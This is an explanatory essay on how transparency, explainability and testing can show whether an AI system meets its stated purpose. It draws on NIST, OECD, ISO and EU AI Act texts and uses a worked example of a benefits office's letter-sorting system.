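# How transparency, explainability and testing show whether an AI system meets its purpose

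## What must be shown and what the three requirements mean

An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks to screen loan applications, and public offices to route paperwork. Governments, standards bodies and engineering associations have written frameworks for the people who build and use these systems, and three requirements recur in them. Transparency means that information about a system, how it was made, its limits and its outputs is available to those who need it. Explainability is the degree to which people can get an account of how the system produces its outputs. Testing means measuring defined characteristics of the system by a specified, repeatable procedure.

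The reasons given in the frameworks for these requirements include trust, accountability and the right to contest a decision. All three requirements also matter for judging whether the system does what its provider says it is for. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. They are often different organisations, and each knows things the other does not.

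In an invented example, a benefits office gets 1,000 letters a week, and 50 of them are urgent because a payment has stopped or the writer is about to lose a home. The office buys a system that reads each letter and marks it urgent or ordinary. Letters marked urgent go to a caseworker the same day, and the rest join a queue that can take two weeks. The provider claims that the system gets urgent letters to a caseworker on the day they arrive. The office has to decide whether to believe this claim, and on what evidence.

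### The decision that the evidence serves

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made that decision a formal step. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, divides the handling of AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. *Manage*, part of the framework's accompanying playbook, sets out the first item under the "manage" function, MANAGE 1.1, in which the organisation determines whether the system "achieves its intended purpose and stated objectives" and whether to go ahead with building or using it.

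Deciding whether an AI system achieves its purpose is separate from deciding whether to use it, though the first decision informs the second. A letter-sorting system might catch every urgent letter and still be a bad purchase, because a clerk with a list of keywords would do nearly as well for a tenth of the money, or because the system exposes private letters to outsiders. NIST points out that AI may be the wrong solution for a given task, and it recommends that organisations formally weigh a system's risks against its benefits.

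For evidence, NIST directs the organisation to the results of the testing and evaluation it has already done under "map" and "measure". It also suggests questions to answer in writing, including how the technical specifications align with the system's goals and how far the metrics are consistent with those goals. These questions address the weakest point in most claims about AI systems, which is the inference from a measured result to the conclusion that the system meets its purpose. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the section of the framework with most of its definitions, leaves both the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgment. Somebody in the benefits office therefore has to decide how many missed letters are too many and take responsibility for that decision.

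All of this comes from version 1.0, which NIST is revising. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note that now heads NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of those changes concerns the definitions of transparency, explainability or validation. On 9 December 2026 the agency released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses as the heading for its AI work in general. Its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The emblem published with the draft still shows the same four functions, but wording such as that of MANAGE 1.1 could still change before NIST settles on a final text.

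### What happened, how, and why

NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as separate characteristics that support one another. In its shorthand, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information can include design decisions, training data, the model's structure, the system's intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms that underlie how the system works. Interpretability refers to the meaning of the system's output in the context of what it was designed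 to do.

Suppose a tenant writes to the benefits office about an eviction and the system marks the letter ordinary. A log of when the system read the letter, which version was running and which mark it gave provides transparency about what happened. Explainability requires an account of how the system reached that mark, in this case that it relies heavily on certain phrases and the letter contained none of them. Interpretability concerns whether the clerk understands what "ordinary" means on the screen. The clerk needs to know that the system found no sign of urgency, that the letter will now wait up to two weeks, and that no person has judged that it can wait that long.

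The difference between "how" and "why" is small, and other writers draw the line elsewhere. Many researchers use "interpretability" for the study of a model's inner workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. *Transparency and Explainability*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, treats interpretability as part of transparency. It describes interpretability as the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context, which covers two of NIST's three questions.

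NIST gives a good reason for wanting explainable systems: people can debug and monitor them more easily, and document and audit them more thoroughly. Used in this way, an explanation helps people find out whether and where the system fails. NIST also gives two weaker reasons, which are about how people feel. It writes that transparency increases confidence in a system, and that explainability and interpretability rest on the assumption that people perceive risk when they cannot make sense of an output. But a clerk who finds the system's reasons sensible may feel confident in it even if it misses most of the urgent letters, so that confidence is not evidence that the system works.

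### Verification, validation and the letters that went missing

A later document, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), is more exact about the vocabulary of checking and distinguishes four words that people often use interchangeably. It is an outline for a text that NIST plans to submit to the committee that represents the United States in AI standards work at ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.

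Evaluation is the broadest term. It covers determining, in numbers or in prose, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria, as long as the evaluators define and document the criteria and the method. An office that compares several vendors' products is evaluating them, and so is an assessor who checks a system against a standard.

Verification evaluates whether a system meets the specification its developers were building to, while validation evaluates whether it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST takes both ideas from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, which describes validation as confirmation through objective evidence.

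Testing is one method evaluators can use for either goal. NIST describes it as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Its examples are scoring a system on how many inputs from a fixed dataset it answers with the standard response, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. An office could also learn a good deal about whether a system meets its needs without testing it, by interviewing caseworkers.

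The benefits office example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the office's contract with the provider specifies that the system must mark at least 95% of letters correctly. The provider tests the system on 1,000 old letters that staff have sorted by hand, 50 urgent and 950 ordinary. The system marks 960 of them correctly, or 96%, so it meets its specification and verification succeeds.

Of the 40 errors, 10 are ordinary letters that the system marked urgent, each of which takes up a few minutes of a caseworker's time. The other 30 are urgent letters that it marked ordinary. It therefore caught only 20 of the 50 urgent letters, and the office needed it to catch at least 45. Its recall, the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch, is 20/50, or 40%. The system passed verification on this test run but fails validation on it, because it doesn't do what the office bought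 it to do.

The provider ran the test properly, but the specification is at fault. Because 95% of the letters are ordinary, a program that marked every letter ordinary would get 950 out of 1,000 right and also satisfy the contract, without catching any urgent letters. A system can also fail verification and still serve its purpose. If the contract required an answer within one second per letter and the system took three, it would fail, but the delay would not matter to an office that opens its post once a day.

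Following the advice in NIST's framework would have exposed the problem early. The framework recommends that accuracy measures include false positive and false negative rates, and the performance of people and the system working together. It also recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and mentions breaking results down by data segment. A false negative rate of 60% (30 of 50 urgent letters missed) printed beside the 96% would have stopped the purchase, or at least started an argument about the contract.

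The provider perhaps did not see this because it had no way to know how serious a missed letter is. Validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's particular needs. NIST's outline describes how this knowledge is split along the supply chain. A model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will employ it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. A provider that has a specification can therefore verify a system alone, but it can hardly validate one without the end user's knowledge.

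NIST also cautions against expecting too much certainty from these results. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Some characteristics of systems based on large language models are likely impossible to establish with complete certainty, so evaluators will often have to settle for findings about tendencies and likelihoods. Results also become outdated because the environment changes and some systems keep learning. An organisation that "determines" under MANAGE 1.1 that a system achieves its purpose is therefore judging that the evidence is currently strong enough.

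### The same words in other frameworks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The standard is a political commitment and is not legally binding. It covers transparency and explainability in one principle but has no separate principle for testing. It lists "test, evaluate, verify and validate" as one phase in the life of a system. Under other principles, systems should function appropriately in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and those who build and run them should be accountable for their proper functioning.

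The OECD's commentary on the shared principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, gives transparency several meanings. The first is disclosing that AI is in use, and then comes helping people understand how developers built and trained a system and how it operates. The OECD adds that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone and may be trade secrets. That limit is reasonable if the aim is to inform consumers, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to repeat the provider's test, because the provider may withhold the test letters.

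The OECD sees explainability as a way for people affected by an outcome to understand how the system reached it and to challenge it. In the benefits case, the affected person is the tenant. NIST is mainly concerned with the people who operate, oversee and use a system, who in this case are the clerk and the clerk's manager. An explanation might satisfy the tenant ("your letter did not mention a court date"), but the manager may learn nothing from it about the other 29 missed letters.

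The European Union's AI Act, unlike the OECD's standard, is law, and it addresses the claim at issue more directly. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system's performance as its "ability […] to achieve its intended purpose", and it ties that purpose to what the provider has stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The article does not define transparency or explainability, so readers have to work out their meanings from how the Act uses the words, and it uses "transparency" in more than one way.

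The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", which NIST would call interpretability. The instructions for use must also state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested and validated it, the circumstances that could affect that level and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act therefore groups under transparency what NIST divides among three characteristics, and adds the test results. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

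The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that set out its reasoning, support the same reading. Recital 27, quoted in the unofficial guide *Transparency Obligations*, describes transparency as developing and using systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, and informs deployers of its capabilities and limitations. The OECD, however, moved traceability to its principle on accountability in 2024. Recital 72, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, is more relevant here because it states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and evaluate its functionality, so transparency in that sense is partly meant to let the buyer check the claim.

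Article 50 of the Act is also a transparency rule, but it has little to do with checking a system. As the European Commission summarises it, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, among other things. The benefits office could announce that a machine sorts its post without revealing anything about the 30 letters. Article 86 entitles individuals to an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions that harm them, which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes as an obligation on deployers. This is close to the OECD's idea of explainability, though the Act doesn't call it that.

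Under ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard from 2022, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders, which is close to NIST's definition. The standard defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. According to a note in the standard, this is meant to answer the question "why?", whereas NIST assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability. Two experts using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is explainable.

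The word "validation" causes more confusion because its meaning in the AI Act differs from its meaning in ISO 9000. In the Act, as among machine learning engineers, validation data is what developers use to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings. They use testing data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before release. A provider that reports good results "on validation data" may therefore mean that the system did well on the letters its engineers used to adjust it. Someone who knows the word from ISO 9000 would think the system had been shown to work for its intended use.

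"Verification" also has a looser sense, much broader than comparing a system with its specification. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for every activity that checks compliance with the Act, and divides these activities into controls and testing. Controls deal with process, such as whether audit logs exist or whether a human can override the system, and they establish accountability and traceability. Testing provides empirical evidence about the system's behaviour. The division is useful because it separates evidence that an organisation works carefully from evidence that its system works.

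The engineers' association IEEE includes effectiveness among the general principles of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). Under this principle, those who create and operate autonomous and intelligent systems should provide evidence that the systems are effective and fit for their purpose. Transparency is a separate principle on the same list. This separation seems right because it makes demonstrating fitness for purpose a duty in itself. Readers of the OECD's text have to infer that duty from "function appropriately" and "proper functioning".

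### Why one requirement cannot stand in for another

The first of NIST's two warnings about its definitions is that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. If the provider of the letter system published everything, including a table with the 30 missed letters, the system would be highly transparent but would still fail the people who wrote those letters. NIST adds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has these qualities. Without the published table, the office could not check the provider's claim about the system and discover that it is wrong.

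The second warning is that addressing each characteristic individually will not ensure that a system is trustworthy. NIST lists seven characteristics (validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, including the control of harmful bias) and describes trustworthiness as only as strong as the weakest of them. It also writes that all seven rarely apply in every setting, so it presumably means the weakest of those that matter in the case at hand. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base of its scheme and a necessary condition for trustworthiness, so openness and explanation cannot make up for their absence.

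The characteristics can also conflict. NIST mentions a possible trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. According to the OECD, making a system explainable may mean cutting its variables down to a set small enough for humans to follow, which can hurt performance on complex problems. Suppose the benefits office complains about unclear reasons, and the provider replaces the model with one that looks for a dozen phrases. The clerks can now follow every decision, and the documentation is still on file, but the 96% in the old test report comes from a system the office no longer uses. Three people, each responsible for one requirement, could sign off their own part in good faith without anyone noticing that the test result doesn't apply to the new model.

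| Requirement | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What is the system, what is it for, what did it do, and what do its makers know about its limits? | Is this information correct, and is the performance good enough for the purpose? |
| Explainability | How did the system arrive at this output, and what does the output mean to the person who has to use it? | Does the account match what produced the output, and was the output right? |
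| Testing | How well did this version do on these cases, by this measure? | Does the measure fit the purpose, and will the result hold for new cases in daily use? |

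## Stating the purpose so that it can be tested

A test result is evidence that a system meets its purpose only if the stated purpose is precise enough that a bad result would contradict it. "The system helps staff deal with urgent post" is too vague, because no number of missed letters would prove it false. Making such a statement testable takes several decisions, which people usually make, or forget to make, before testing begins.

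### From a wish to a claim that can fail

A benefits office larger than the one that bought the 96% system might get 10,000 letters a month, 200 of them urgent, and want every urgent letter to reach a caseworker within a day. The office and its provider can develop a testable claim by taking the following steps in order.

| Decision | What the office writes down |
|---|---|
| Users and setting | Post-room clerks and caseworkers, who handle scanned letters on working days |
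| Outcome wanted | Urgent letters reach a caseworker within a day |
| Measurable requirement | The system flags the urgent letters, and few enough others for caseworkers to keep up |
| Metric | Recall (the share of urgent letters it flags) and the share of all letters it flags |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 95% of urgent letters, and at most 10% of all letters |
| Conditions excluded | Pages the scanner cannot read, which a clerk sorts by hand |

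The order matters because each line depends on the ones above it. The smaller office's contract started with a metric, the share of letters marked correctly, and nobody had asked what outcome it was meant to secure.

To pass, a system must catch at least 190 of the 200 urgent letters and flag at most 1,000 of the 10,000. If it flags 1,000 letters and catches 190 urgent ones, 19% of its flags are right and caseworkers open 810 ordinary letters unnecessarily. The flagged pile still contains more than nine times as many urgent letters as 1,000 picked at random, which would include about 20 because only 2% of the post is urgent. A caseworker who didn't know this could easily conclude that the tool is broken, since about four in five of its flags are wrong.

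Neither threshold would be enough alone. A program that flags every letter catches all 200 urgent ones, and a program that flags nothing stays well below 10%. Plain accuracy is misleading here, as it was for the smaller office, because the program that flags nothing scores 98% while the passing system scores 91.8%.

The thresholds apply to the model, but the outcome also depends on how quickly the office reads the flagged letters. Over 20 working days, 1,000 flags is 50 a day. If the caseworkers can read only 40, the backlog grows by ten letters a day, and within a week a flagged letter waits longer than a day even though the model meets both thresholds. The office therefore has to state its reading capacity as a condition of the claim, or lower the 10% threshold.

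Exclusions need the same care because they can weaken a claim without changing its headline number. If the scanner failed on 40 of the 200 urgent letters, the 95% claim would cover only the other 160. It would hold if the system handled 152 of them correctly, which is 76% of all the urgent letters. The exclusion is acceptable if a clerk sorts the unreadable letters on the day they arrive, and somebody also has to check that this happens.

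The suggested actions in *Measure*, the measurement section of NIST's playbook, cover much of this. NIST advises organisations to find metrics that demonstrate whether a system is fit for purpose and works as claimed, and to define acceptable limits for performance, including the distribution of errors. It also advises them to record the metrics they considered but did not use. A note that overall accuracy was rejected because a program that flags nothing scores 98% would keep the next buyer from repeating the smaller office's mistake.

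### The intended purpose in European law

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the setting and conditions of that use, as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Use outside that purpose can still concern the provider if it is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines separately.

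The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, interpret this definition. They cover whether a system is high-risk under the Act, but the Commission notes that the intended purpose also matters for assessing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission wants providers to describe a system's functions and use without ambiguity about scope, and to describe the various contexts if they intend the system for more than one.

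Under the draft, a provider that rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service still falls into the high-risk category if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote those uses. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. Suppose the provider of the letter system describes it in the manual as an aid for sorting readable scans, but promises in the brochure that no emergency will ever wait. The legal definition includes sales materials, so the provider can hardly tell a disappointed buyer that only the manual counts, and a test based only on the manual would not check the promise in the brochure.

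The purpose of a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot that can draft, translate or sort almost anything, is harder to identify because providers often name no particular use. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as also covering agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose.

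The rule stops a provider from avoiding responsibility by promising nothing in particular. It does not produce a testable claim, though, because no single recall figure or threshold applies to a purpose that covers hiring, credit and benefits. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that representative evaluations of general-purpose systems are technically difficult to design, which makes it hard to say definitively what such systems can do. A provider could test its system for each high-risk use it allows, but excluding those uses in every document is much cheaper. Many providers will presumably do that, and a deployer who wants such a use will have to find the evidence elsewhere.

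The guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final text would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

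### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not say what level is appropriate. In its request for technical standards, the Commission explained "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out that this is different from the statistic called accuracy. The paper identifies four choices that developers make before calling a system accurate enough, and argues that each requires a judgement about whose losses matter and how much. Its worked example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

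Developers first choose a metric. One skin cancer app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that this figure has the same weakness as the smaller office's 96%. A missed melanoma also lowers accuracy no more than a needless referral does. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, doesn't count missed cases. A developer can multiply the more serious kind of error by a factor, but doing so assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a clinic's efficiency, which some ethicists dispute. The benefits office has made a similar trade-off without saying so, because at its limits it accepts 810 needless readings to catch 190 urgent letters, or about four for each urgent letter.

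If they use more than one metric, they must decide how to balance them. A common method is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The passing letter system has a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.95, so its F1 is about 0.32. A rival that flags only 200 letters and catches 80 urgent ones has a precision and a recall of 0.40, and an F1 of 0.40. By this score the rival is better, although it leaves 120 urgent letters in the slow queue. The general version of the formula has a parameter, β, that gives recall more weight:

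Fβ = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

With β set to 2, the passing system scores about 0.53 and the rival stays at 0.40, so the ranking reverses. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how much weight the person who chose β gave to missed letters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see clear advantages in reporting the metrics separately, as the office does with its two thresholds. They add that somebody still has to make that judgement when setting a threshold for each metric.

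Choosing test data involves more than statistics, because the developer decides which groups the test will represent well. In the paper's melanoma example, the disease can look different in different populations, so a developer tries to keep the proportions of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis in the test set the same as in the full data. With several such properties, this takes a very large dataset or a compromise. The usual compromise preserves each proportion separately but can lose the combinations, so a test set with the right share of Black patients and the right share of women may still have too few Black women to show how well the system works for them. In the letter example, the 95% threshold allows ten misses a month. If 20 of the urgent letters come from people writing in a second language, all ten misses could fall among them, and the system would pass while missing half of that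 group's urgent letters. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom they intend the system to be used. This would reveal such a result if the provider had thought of second-language writers as a group.

The last thing to set is the threshold. If it is based on human performance, someone has to decide whether to use the average human or the best available. The right threshold also depends on what the system replaces. If a hospital uses the melanoma software instead of a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, the authors argue, the software should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. For the benefits office, a 95% threshold means accepting that ten people a month who have lost their income or are about to lose their home will wait up to two weeks,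 and no calculation shows that ten is the right number.

The paper is a legal and technical analysis and does not measure how often developers choose badly. Its central claim still holds, because the letter figures above show that the same system can win or lose depending on the formula. Technical standards are unlikely to settle these choices. The paper predicts that the European standard on accuracy, still being drafted, will prescribe procedures and leave the judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the Act's planned standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

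### When the measure replaces the aim

A developer can make all four choices carefully and still test for the wrong thing. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. Developers train a system towards something they have data on, but its purpose is often something they have no data on, such as need.

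American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing attention and appointment slots to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. They obtained its scores for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they should join. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the medical records.

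At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the algorithm predicted health care costs, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are just as sick. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

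Cost seemed an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a provider who tested the algorithm against cost could honestly have reported good results. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and data on what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers seldom get all three. They studied one product at one hospital, but they describe it as typical of a class of tools applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

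Even a perfect predictor of need would have involved another substitution, of need for benefit. The programme aims to help the patients who will benefit most, and finding them means estimating how much difference the extra care would make to each one. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients benefit most. That assumption may be roughly right, but comparing the scores with patients' health cannot confirm it.

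The benefits office could make the same mistake with its old letters. Suppose the provider counts a past letter as urgent if staff answered it within a day. Staff may have answered some letters quickly because the writer also telephoned, so the system would learn to recognise letters from people who telephone. A recall of 95% against those labels would then be weak evidence that the system finds urgent letters from people who only write. The office can guard against this by checking, in a sample of old letters, whether a payment had stopped or the writer later lost a home. This is a question of what researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

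### Purposes that no system can meet, or fail

Some purposes are impossible for any system to meet, and the choice of metric then hardly matters. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) begins its classification of AI failures with impossible tasks, which no AI can ever perform, so any criticism should be aimed at the task itself. It separates these from engineering failures, such as a bad design, a faulty implementation or a missing safety feature, which a better team could have avoided.

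Some tasks are conceptually impossible because a large scientific or philosophical literature has discredited the idea behind them. Judging claimants' honesty from their handwriting is probably one of these tasks. A provider could still produce a test on which its system scored well, perhaps because handwriting reflects the writer's age or schooling, but the score would not measure honesty.

Other tasks make sense but are impossible in practice. Raji and colleagues argue that many predictive policing tools attempt such tasks. They also point to American health records, which are often inaccurate, miscoded, fragmented and incomplete, so the available data do not match the intended use. These obstacles come from policy, data or social choices, and a task that is impossible for one group of developers may be feasible for another with better records.

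The letter system could have the same problem. Suppose 30 of the 200 urgent letters say only "please call me about my claim". Nothing in the text separates them from hundreds of routine requests, so a reader with nothing but the letter can reliably identify only about 170, or 85%. The system then cannot meet the 95% threshold unless it also flags many vague letters, which may break the 10% limit. Before it signs anything, the office can run a small test by giving a few hundred old letters to experienced caseworkers, without the case files, and counting how many urgent ones they identify. If they do badly, the office may need to connect the system to payment records, which would show that a payment has stopped, because a better model reading the same letters would not help.

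A vague purpose creates the opposite problem, because no system can fail it. "Supports caseworkers in prioritising correspondence" describes both the passing system and its rival that misses 120 urgent letters. Such a claim can mislead a buyer without being false, and the interim international report warns that misleading advertising of general-purpose AI could become a substantial source of risk. The office's simplest defence is to ask the provider what result would make it withdraw the claim, and to put the answer in the contract.

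### Who may set the purpose

The legal definition leaves the intended purpose to the provider, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines it for multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, because the user determines the specific use. A user with a high-risk use may then take on the provider's legal duties under Article 25. The Commission's draft supports this view only in part. Under the draft, a deployer takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. But if the provider's own materials already include high-risk uses, a deployer who adopts one has arguably not changed the purpose, and the duties should stay with the provider. So if a benefits office uses a general chatbot to handle its post, the wording of the provider's materials may determine whether the office has to produce the evidence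 itself.

Neither reading gives the people who write the letters a say. NIST recommends consulting affected communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides whether to consult them. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Such an assessment can reveal an objection, but it doesn't give the objectors a vote on the system's purpose.

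Suppose a tenants' association argues that a letter is also urgent when the writer has run out of money for food, which would add 120 letters a month to the 200 the office counts as urgent. The system flags 30 of the additional letters. It catches 190 of 200 urgent letters, or 95%, under the office's definition and passes, but under the association's definition it catches 220 of 320, or 69%, and fails badly. Both sides can agree on what each letter says and whether the system flagged it, because the letters and flags are the same in both calculations.

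More testing cannot resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what the office owes to people who have no money for food. Whoever is responsible for the benefits service should decide that, perhaps the legislature that wrote its rules. The testers can report the result under both definitions and name who chose between them. If they publish only the 95%, the association won't be able to tell that its definition would have changed the verdict.

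## Documenting the system so that others can check the claim

People outside the provider can check a claim about an AI system only if someone has written down the claim, the system it concerns and how the testers got their result. An assessor needs the full technical file, a deployer needs instructions that state the system's limits, and the public can use a summary. If a tenant asks why her letter about an eviction waited two weeks, the office needs a log entry for that letter to answer her.

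AI developers already write informal versions of these documents. They publish a model card with a model to summarise its intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from and what it is suitable for. The AI Act requires much of the same content for high-risk systems, and NIST has drafted voluntary templates for it.

### The technical file, the instructions and the log

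Article 11 of the *EU AI Act* requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies (outside assessors that governments designate) the information they need to check this.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file. The file must give the system's intended purpose, provider and version. The provider must state what it designed the system to optimise and where the training data came from. It must describe the testing data and metrics, and attach test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also state how accurate it expects the system to be for its intended purpose, and explain why the performance metrics suit this system.

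Some of these items would have caused trouble for the providers in earlier examples. The company that sold the smaller benefits office its 96% system would have had to explain in writing why the share of correct marks was a good metric. A truthful entry on what the hospital algorithm optimises would have shown any reader that it predicted costs instead of illness.

Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers repeat the purpose and the tested accuracy and, where appropriate, specify the input data the system needs. This specification matters if an office's old scanner produces fainter pages than those in the provider's test, because the provider's figures may not hold for the office's post. The letter system may fall outside these rules, since it sorts post and does not decide claims, but Annex IV would still be a good checklist for the office's contract.

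Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the systems in use. For most systems, the article does not list what each log entry must contain. In the letter system, an entry needs at least the letter's reference number, the time, the system version that processed it, the score and the resulting mark. An engineer could then run the scan of the tenant's letter through the same version and check whether the system marks it ordinary again. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. An office that deleted its logs after six months could not trace a letter for an appeal that reached a tribunal in the eighth month.

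The Act does not require providers to publish the file. Providers object that a file this detailed would reveal their trade secrets to competitors, which is a good argument against publication, but the file goes to authorities and assessors, who must keep business secrets confidential. This arrangement disadvantages the deployer, who receives the instructions but has no general right to the file. If the benefits office wants to see the test letters or the signed reports, it has to negotiate for them, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

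Sometimes the provider lacks the information too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system built around another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the hiring system is legally responsible for it but depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information it has to document.

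The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the supplier of a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a company turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and a benefits office that adapts the chatbot for a high-risk use anyway would have to test it without the company's help.

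The same regulation lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission is to draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it. This will help a small firm that makes a single product, but the form could leave out information an assessor needs. If it let a provider describe its test data only as "past correspondence", the assessor couldn't tell whether those letters resembled the ones a real benefits office receives.

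### NIST's templates for public documents

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), also known as NIST AI 300-1, sets out what AI providers could tell the public. It is a draft for a voluntary standard. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and expects that the next revision may be the last before it submits the text to the standards bodies.

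The draft has a base template for datasets and another for models. Any interested party can extend these with a "profile" for a particular kind of use, and the draft includes a default profile for each template. The table lists the fields in the default model profile that relate to purpose, alongside the corresponding duties in the AI Act.

| Information | AI Act (high-risk systems) | NIST default model profile |
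|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Intended purpose, in the technical file and the instructions | Intended Use, recommended; Intended Task, recommended if there is a defined task |
| Uses to avoid | Foreseeable misuse that may create risks, in the instructions | Limitations, recommended if the provider knows of likely unsuitable uses; Out-of-Scope Use, optional |
| Which version the testers used | Version, in the technical file | Version Identifier, recommended if outsiders can access the model |
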